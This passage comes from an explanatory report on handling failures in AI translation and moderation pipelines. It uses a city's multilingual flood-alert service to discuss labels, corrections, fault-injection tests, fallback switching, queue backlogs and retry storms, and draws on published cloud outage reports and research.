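| Digital Services Act, published error rates | February 17, 2024 | Only as part of an average |
| US health rule on machine translation | July 5, 2024 | No, but it forbids unreviewed text as a fallback |
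| Ofcom's access services code | Before the 2021 outage | Yes, but only for television subtitles, signing and audio description |

### Whether readers act on labels

The AI Act's label is based on the idea that people read a text differently once they know a machine wrote it, but the experimental evidence for this is patchy.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. Almost 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much the message changed their opinions or how accurate they thought it was. The experiment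 on car-crash summaries found much the same for memory.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, tested nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered belief in it, whether the headline was true or false, partly because people assumed no human had been involved. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false.

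The two results can be reconciled because a policy argument contains reasons that readers can weigh without caring who wrote them, while a bare headline has to be taken on trust. If this explains the difference, an AI label could make some residents doubt a correct evacuation alert, which is more like a headline. A European city can avoid that by having a person review the translation, which removes the need for the label, or by specifying in the label what the machine did, such as "Written by the city's duty officer, translated by software."

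Warnings about errors have a similar weakness. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people hard reasoning and estimation questions. Each person answered alone, saw a language model's advice with one of three safeguards, such as a disclaimer, and answered again. The safeguards made people follow bad advice less often, but generally did not help them judge when to follow the advice.

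None of these studies tested the kind of notice in the flood service's table, which reports a particular failure and gives the reader something to do. I expect it to work better than a general caution because the reader does not have to work out which sentence is wrong, but that is only a guess.

People also stop noticing constant warnings. The Commission's guidelines mention this "banner blindness" and ask for disclosures in proportion to the setting. If one translation in 200 has a serious error, a warning on every translation is a false alarm 199 times out of 200. If the city warns readers only about translations that its automatic checks have flagged and nobody has yet cleared, about one warning in 12 will be justified. Any legally required permanent label should be small and always look the same, so that the city can save the colored box at the top of the page for actual failures.

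### Updates while the fault lasts

Since its outages in late 2025, Cloudflare has promised to update customers at predictable intervals during an incident, such as every 30 or 60 minutes, even when the only news is that engineers are still testing a fix. It has also set up a communications team that works alongside the engineers and has practiced its part in drills. The company admits that it did not always tell customers clearly what its engineers had noticed during an incident. These are the company's promises and not a measured result, but a fixed interval addresses Channel 4's difficulty because it doesn't depend on knowing when the repair will be finished.

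Unlike Cloudflare's customers, mostly technical staff who want to plan their day, the city's readers will soon silence their phones if they get a text every half hour saying there is still no Vietnamese translation. The city should post the half-hourly updates on its page and on a recorded phone line, and text readers only when they have something new to do or when it has promised a text. The person writing the updates should not also be repairing the software, which in a small control room may mean calling in a colleague from the library.

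### Correcting a text that people already have

Notices and updates help people who know that something is missing. People who received a fluent alert that gave the wrong hour don't know that anything is wrong, so the city has to seek them out.

Suppose the city sends "Leave after 10 p.m." to 800 phones on its Vietnamese list at 7:52, and the bilingual reader notices the error at 7:58. The correction should go to the same phones, by the same route and in the same language: "Leave BEFORE 10 p.m. Our 7:52 message said after 10. That was wrong." The instruction comes first because some people will read only the first line. The correction also has to state the mistake, because people with two contradictory messages from the city need to know which one to believe.

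The model that wrote "after" should not translate the correction. A translator can approve a few correction sentences in advance, with blanks for the times, and store them with the evacuation templates. If no template covers the error, the quickest safe message is "Ignore our 7:52 message", followed by a phone number.

If 85% of the 800 recipients read the correction within the hour, 120 will still have seen only the wrong message. The city can work out who they might be only if it recorded which phones received which version and its messages show when they have been opened, which ordinary texts usually do not. If it can identify them, eight people making two-minute calls can reach all 120 in half an hour. Otherwise the calls should start with the households closest to the river. A Vietnamese radio station, a church or the manager of a large apartment building may reach people faster than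 calls from a list, and someone should collect these contacts' phone numbers before the flood.

Copies of the alert are also hard to correct. A resident may have forwarded it to relatives who are not on the list, and a local news site may have quoted it. The city should correct its own page at once, add a dated note describing the error in the earlier version, and send the correction to every outlet it knows has used the text. If the city changed the hour without a note, a reader with a screenshot of the old version might think the screenshot was fake.

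After the flood, the city should publish a postmortem. Cloudflare commits to explaining what happened, why, and which specific changes will prevent a repeat. The city should also report how many people received the wrong text, in which language, for how long, and who noticed. It should give the worst figure as well as the average, which Anthropic's status page did not do in 2025.

The city's lawyers may object that all this is an admission of fault. They have a point, and a city may reasonably leave out the name of the officer on duty. But the people who got the message already know it was wrong, and some of them will decide whether to trust the next one by whether the city told them the truth about this one. Few of them will look for a report on the city's website, so the city should text them a link to it in Vietnamese.

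## Testing the fallbacks and returning to normal

In an ordinary month, the flood service doesn't send its Vietnamese evacuation template, hold replies during a filter outage, or phone the translator at night. If one of these fallbacks is broken, the staff may not find out until there is a flood.

Code that runs only when something else fails has a poor record. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2015) studied 198 randomly chosen, user-reported failures in five widely used data storage and processing systems. In 48 of them, all or most users lost access or data. In 92% of those 48, the software had detected a minor error, but the code for handling it caused an outage. Trivial mistakes, such as an error handler that did nothing, caused 35% of the 48. One cluster of 4,000 machines went down because an error handler contained only a log message and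 a "TODO" note. Running the faulty lines once would have exposed the mistakes behind another 23%, so simple checks could have prevented more than half of the 48.

The sample leaves out errors that the software handled correctly, so the 92% is not the chance that error-handling code will fail. The software in these cases also received an explicit error, which an AI step often doesn't give when it fails.

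Releasing software gradually does not ensure that all of its code gets tested. According to Google's report on its June 2025 cloud outage, quoted by Willison (2025), the company released a new feature region by region, but the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, which nobody made during the release. Somebody made such a change two weeks later, and the code failed because it lacked proper error handling.

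### Injecting failures on purpose

Engineers can run this code before an emergency by fault injection, which means deliberately causing a failure and observing the result. In the flood service, a small program would sit between the translation model and the next step and replace the model's answer with a bad one. It should be able to imitate every failure the city has planned for, including no answer, a late answer, an empty text, an apology instead of a translation, and a fluent but wrong translation.

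A fallback that handles one kind of failure may not handle another. In October 2025, a fault in DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's cloud services depend on, caused a long outage. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that the company's support site was designed to bypass an account-data system if that system's responses failed. During the outage, the system returned invalid responses instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. A test that only switched the account-data system off would not have revealed this problem.

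*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a benchmark that covers both cases. It injects seven kinds of detectable fault, such as timeouts, partial responses and stale material. In a separate test, it replaces correct outputs with plausible wrong ones to measure the silent failure rate, the share of completed outputs that are wrong and undetected.

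To test the city's checks, a translator could put an error in each of 40 approved translations by changing the hour, turning "by" into "after", or dropping "not" from the line about the underpass. If the checks catch 36 of the 40, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 97%. The measured rate will probably be too high, since people tend to plant errors they have already thought of. Adding every real mistake to the set as it turns up would help.

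Incomplete text deserves more tests than a service outage. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran teams of AI agents more than 29,000 times while losing, delaying or damaging the messages between them. Among 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate signal, but this rose to 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing. The overall share depends on the study's mix of faults, so it is weak evidence about translation services. The difference makes sense, though, because a missing message tends to stop the next step, while a partial message lets it continue.

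Zhou and colleagues also checked whether each planned fault had reached its target, and counted only the 15,882 that had. Without that check, a system can pass a test because the fault never reached it. Tests should also be repeatable. *ContinuityBench* (2026), which tests switching between AI providers, uses a fixed list that assigns each of 150 conversations one point of failure and one substitute provider, so that two versions of the software can be compared on identical faults. The city could run the same list of faults before and after every change to its pipeline.

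Text injected during a test must not reach residents. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), the injection software adds a special header to every false response. The program that sends the city's alerts could block any text marked this way unless it is addressed to the control room's test phones. The software can also make faults permanent, brief or intermittent, and an intermittent fault is the best test of how a system returns to normal.

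### The flood service's test sheet

The time limits below are invented, but each is based on what the output is for. A test fails if the text arrives after the limit, even if the text is correct.

| Failure injected | Expected behavior | Time limit | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither vendor answers the translation request | The Vietnamese template goes out and the translator's phone rings | 1 minute | Bilingual reader, on the Vietnamese test phone |
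| A translation arrives 20 minutes late | The software files it and sends nothing to phones | At once | Engineer, in the log |
| Success code with an empty text | The template goes out | 1 minute | Bilingual reader |
| Success code with an apology in English | The language check stops it and the template goes out | 1 minute | Bilingual reader |
| Fluent Vietnamese that says "leave after 10 p.m." | The bilingual reader notices and the duty officer sends a correction | 15 minutes | Emergency manager |
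| Summary without the deadline | The officer's first two sentences go out | 2 minutes | Duty officer |
| No score from the reply filter | The page holds the reply and tells its author why | 1 minute | Whoever is responsible for the city's page |
| Wrong hour in five of the 50 morning test translations | An alarm reaches the engineer | Same morning | Emergency manager |
| The on-call translator does not pick up | The software phones a second translator | 5 minutes | Duty officer |
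| A reply filter that works and fails by turns for an hour | The page stays in one mode | 1 hour | Engineer |

The bilingual reader should not know when the wrong hour is coming, or the test will measure only whether they can spot an error they expect. The engineer who wrote a check should not decide alone whether it passed.

### Live traffic and drills

A test sheet covers only the failures somebody listed. Running the fallback all the time alongside the main method would expose others. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* advises this and suggests choosing between the two answers at random.

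A news site could test its fallback cheaply by sending a random 2% of its 400 daily articles to a second translation vendor. Over a month, that comes to 240 articles, which gives a 95% chance of including at least one example of any fault that affects one article in 80. The site should do this only with a substitute that is nearly as good as its usual model. Showing a random 2% of Vietnamese readers an untranslated English article every day, for example, would harm them to benefit everyone else.

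The flood service has too little traffic to test its fallbacks on a percentage of messages, but it can use the monthly siren test, which it announces to every list. It can send one month's announcement through the Vietnamese template, the next through the second vendor, and the third in English under the Vietnamese notice. Each route then runs four times a year on real phones, with a message that doesn't ask anyone to leave home.

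Software tests don't show whether people know what to do. Cloudflare protects its own systems with its own security products, so an outage of its network could lock out the engineers who have to repair it. Emergency access used to be limited to a handful of people and a few tools. After the outages of late 2025, the company built backup access for 18 key services, practiced in small teams, and held an engineering-wide drill with more than 200 people on April 7, 2026. It has not said how many of them got in or how long it took, so it's hard to judge from the drill how ready the company is.

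Google found the same dependence in 2017, when a fault logged 350 million users out of their devices and services. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* reports that its teams had expected to coordinate the response on the company's own chat and video products. It recommends independent backup channels that staff have already tried out.

In the city's version, the emergency manager would pick an evening twice a year and tell the duty officer that an exercise has begun, without saying which step will fail. The officer should work once without the city's network, which requires having the translators' phone numbers on paper. The translator should get a real call at a realistic hour and be paid for it.

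### Switching back

*JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a Chinese solar telescope in which a language model decides what to observe. The controller repeatedly checks whether the model's service responds. After three consecutive five-second timeouts, it switches from its AI mode to a simpler one, and it switches back after one successful call.

This rule works well if the service is either up or down. During a partial outage, it would cause flapping, or repeated switching between modes. Suppose half the calls fail at random and the controller tests the service every 20 seconds. Three failures in a row would come after 14 tests on average and the next success after two more, so the controller would leave AI mode and return to it about 11 times an hour. The telescope could probably tolerate this, because other software checks every command in either mode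 and the controller logs each switch. On the city's page, a reply posted at 9:04 would appear at once while one posted at 9:07 waited for a person to review it, and residents might well suspect favoritism.

If the controller required ten successful tests in a row before returning to normal, it would need about 2,000 tests on average at that failure rate. Those would take 11 hours, so the controller would effectively stay in the simpler mode. Once the service had really recovered, ten successes would take less than four minutes.

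Flapping can also make an outage worse. During the DynamoDB incident, AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, began using new servers before those servers had received their network settings. Health checks on the new servers alternately failed and passed, so the system kept removing them from service and returning them. The switching overloaded the health checker, which then took more capacity out of service. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Engineers turned off the automatic switching at 9:36, which fixed the connection errors, and turned it back on at 2:09 p.m. The city's software needs a similar manual switch that holds it in one mode.

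*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) analyzes another case, from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. Some servers crashed, and the rest became too busy to report that they were running. The managing software put the servers that had stopped reporting to sleep and woke idle ones to replace them, but servers went to sleep immediately and took longer to wake. Those still running got even more work and stopped reporting too. This continued after the crashed servers had recovered. In the researchers' redesign, the manager waits until the replacements are awake before it puts any server to sleep. A pipeline should likewise keep its substitute running until the returning model has been shown to work.

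An AI model that is responding again may still make mistakes, so the city can require it to translate ten of the city's test bulletins with every hour and place name correct. After that, a busy site would send it 5% of items for 15 minutes, then 25%, then half, and go back a stage if the checks reject more items than usual. At 500 items a minute, the first stage covers 375 items, few enough for people to recheck if something is wrong. AWS took about two and a half hours to relax the limits it had placed on its own services.

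The flood service issues only three bulletins a month, so it can return to the model by type of text instead. Library hours can go back first, and evacuation alerts last, after the bilingual reader has approved a few test translations. More readers get English text with every extra hour in fallback, so the stages should be shorter where the fallback is poor.

### The backlog

A queue that holds items safely during an outage can take much longer to clear than the outage lasted. Suppose a platform passes 500 items a minute through a model, and the model is down for four hours. When it comes back, 120,000 items are waiting. If the model can handle 650 items a minute, new items use 500 of that capacity, leaving 150 a minute for the backlog. Clearing it takes 800 minutes, or 13 hours and 20 minutes.

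In general, recovery time is the outage's length multiplied by the arrival rate and divided by the spare capacity. The same backlog would last 40 hours with a capacity of 550 a minute and four hours with 1,000. AWS's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs* likewise notes that making up for an hour's outage in an hour takes double the usual capacity.

Buying more capacity for the model may only move the queue to the human reviewers. Suppose the model passes one item in ten to reviewers, who can clear 4,000 an hour. At 650 items a minute, the model sends them 3,900 an hour, and they just keep up. At 1,000 a minute, it sends them 6,000 an hour, so when the model catches up after four hours, 8,000 items are waiting for review. Ordinary traffic leaves the reviewers time for 1,000 extra items an hour, so they need another eight hours. Raising the model's capacity by more than half shortens the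 recovery only from about 13 hours to 12.

Something like this happened to AWS when the system that manages its physical servers recovered at 5:28 a.m. and released a mass of delayed work to the system that sets up network connections. The network system slowed down at 6:21 and did not return to normal until 10:36. Those delays caused the flapping in the load balancers.

As with posts held for review, it is usually better to process the newest items first. If the model takes the oldest items first, an item that arrives just after the repair waits about three hours. AWS reports that its customers prefer to have fresh data processed immediately, with the old data following as capacity allows. The system can check each item's age as it leaves the queue and move anything too old to a second queue, which the model works on only when the first is empty. This is unfair to the people who waited through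 the outage, because they then wait longest.

The potential for harm matters more than a message's age, so a report of water in an underpass should go ahead of both queues. During its recovery, AWS slowed background jobs on one of its services to protect requests that people were waiting for.

Many old items are not worth processing. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues* lists keeping a backlog that no longer has value as a common mistake. A translation of "the road is closed until 8 p.m." is useless at midnight, and if an article changed five times during the outage, only the latest version needs translating. If half the 120,000 items are expired or outdated in these ways, the backlog clears in 6 hours and 40 minutes. Dropping an item should mean skipping the AI step, never deleting what somebody wrote. A resident whose reply has expired should get a message that it will not appear,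 with a button to post it again.

The most dangerous item in the flood service's queue is the 7:40 p.m. bulletin, which tells people to leave by 10 p.m. If the translation model recovers at 11:20 and the software translates and sends everything in the queue, 800 phones will receive that order in Vietnamese more than an hour after the deadline. Every alert therefore needs an expiry time, which the sending program should check just before sending.

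### When retries keep the system down

The calculation holds only if each item enters the queue once. If the software that submitted the items resends each one every hour until it gets an answer, the 120,000 waiting items produce 2,000 copies a minute, three times what the model can handle. Even resending each item every 13 hours would use up all the spare capacity.

Unlimited retries can cause a metastable failure. Brooker's *Metastability and Distributed Systems* describes a system working at full speed while nobody benefits, because the callers gave up before their answers came. Farahbakhsh and colleagues reproduced this failure in a small simulation. A server could handle 35 requests per step and received 30 new ones, while the client software resent any unanswered request every four steps. The system recovered from a brief surge, but after a longer one the server spent its time on copies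 of requests it had already answered, and the backlog grew without limit even though the server could have handled the new requests alone.

Doubling the wait between retries fixed the problem in this model. The researchers prefer to put retries in a separate queue and serve original requests first, because that doesn't add long waits. A platform can also reject duplicates by checking their numbers, as the city does with alerts.

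In October 2025, the server-management system at AWS took three hours to recover after a database fault was fixed. When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., the system began renewing its connection to every physical server. There were so many that renewals timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 its engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines, which emptied the queues, and the system recovered at 5:28.

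*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, found mostly in public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them, and engineers reduced the load directly in over 55%. Where the reports gave a duration, outages of four to ten hours were the most common, though companies seldom publish reports on short ones. Metastable failures are rare. *Analyzing metastable failures* (2025), by researchers at Amazon, says ordinary protections prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in the public cloud.

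Reducing load can make an outage worse. Google describes a YouTube outage in which a risky attempt to shed load did not help and set off a chain of further failures. A written procedure, tested beforehand, should name what to pause, in which order, and who may empty a queue. AWS is now building tests of its recovery process as well as of normal operation. The city can test its own recovery by loading 10,000 invented replies into a copy of its system and timing how long it takes to catch up.

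### Redoing what the failure touched

After an announced outage, the flags stored with each text identify everything readers received in place of the normal output. A silent failure leaves no flags, so the engineers have to work out when it began. The alarm gives only the latest possible time. If Wednesday's test passed and Thursday morning's failed, every output since Wednesday's test is suspect, and so are any earlier outputs with faults the test would have missed. The log has to record the model and source version used for each text, or the staff will have to redo everything.

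They then trace each suspect text everywhere it went, including the evening digest, the archive, the translation memory and any data set aside for training a filter. They first correct the texts people can still see and act on. An expired notice in the archive needs only a dated note that the translation was faulty. Corrections go into the slow queue behind new items and pass the same checks. AWS likewise restored its call-center service on October 20 and allowed until October 28 to fill in missing dashboard data. For moderation, the filter should check anything the site published unchecked.

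### What to measure

The daily error rate is a poor guide to all this. Brooker points out that adding retries lowers it, so a team that watches only that rate may add retries and make a large outage more likely. Five other measures are more useful, and the city should track each one separately for every language.

The time to notice runs from the start of a fault, even if someone has to estimate it afterward, to when a person or program recognized it. Counting from the first alarm would make it look as if staff caught every silent failure instantly. The share of items served by a fallback should be small but not zero. If the city's records show none for a year, despite the siren tests, the flag is probably broken.

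For stored text, the age of the oldest displayed item matters more than the average age, which many fresh pages can lower. Queues need a similar measure. AWS records a message's age at the first delivery attempt separately from its age at later attempts, so that a few recipients who are often offline don't hide a general delay.

Reviewers find more published errors when they check more items, so the city should always report the number of errors with the number of items checked. Three errors in 600 translations is a tenth of the error rate of three in 60, but a manager who sees only the error count may reward the department that checks least.

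The last measure is the number of wrong items that nobody corrected. It includes errors that staff found and decided to leave, and errors whose correction went out by a different route from the mistake. If 800 people received the wrong time and the correction appeared only on the website, the item still counts as uncorrected.
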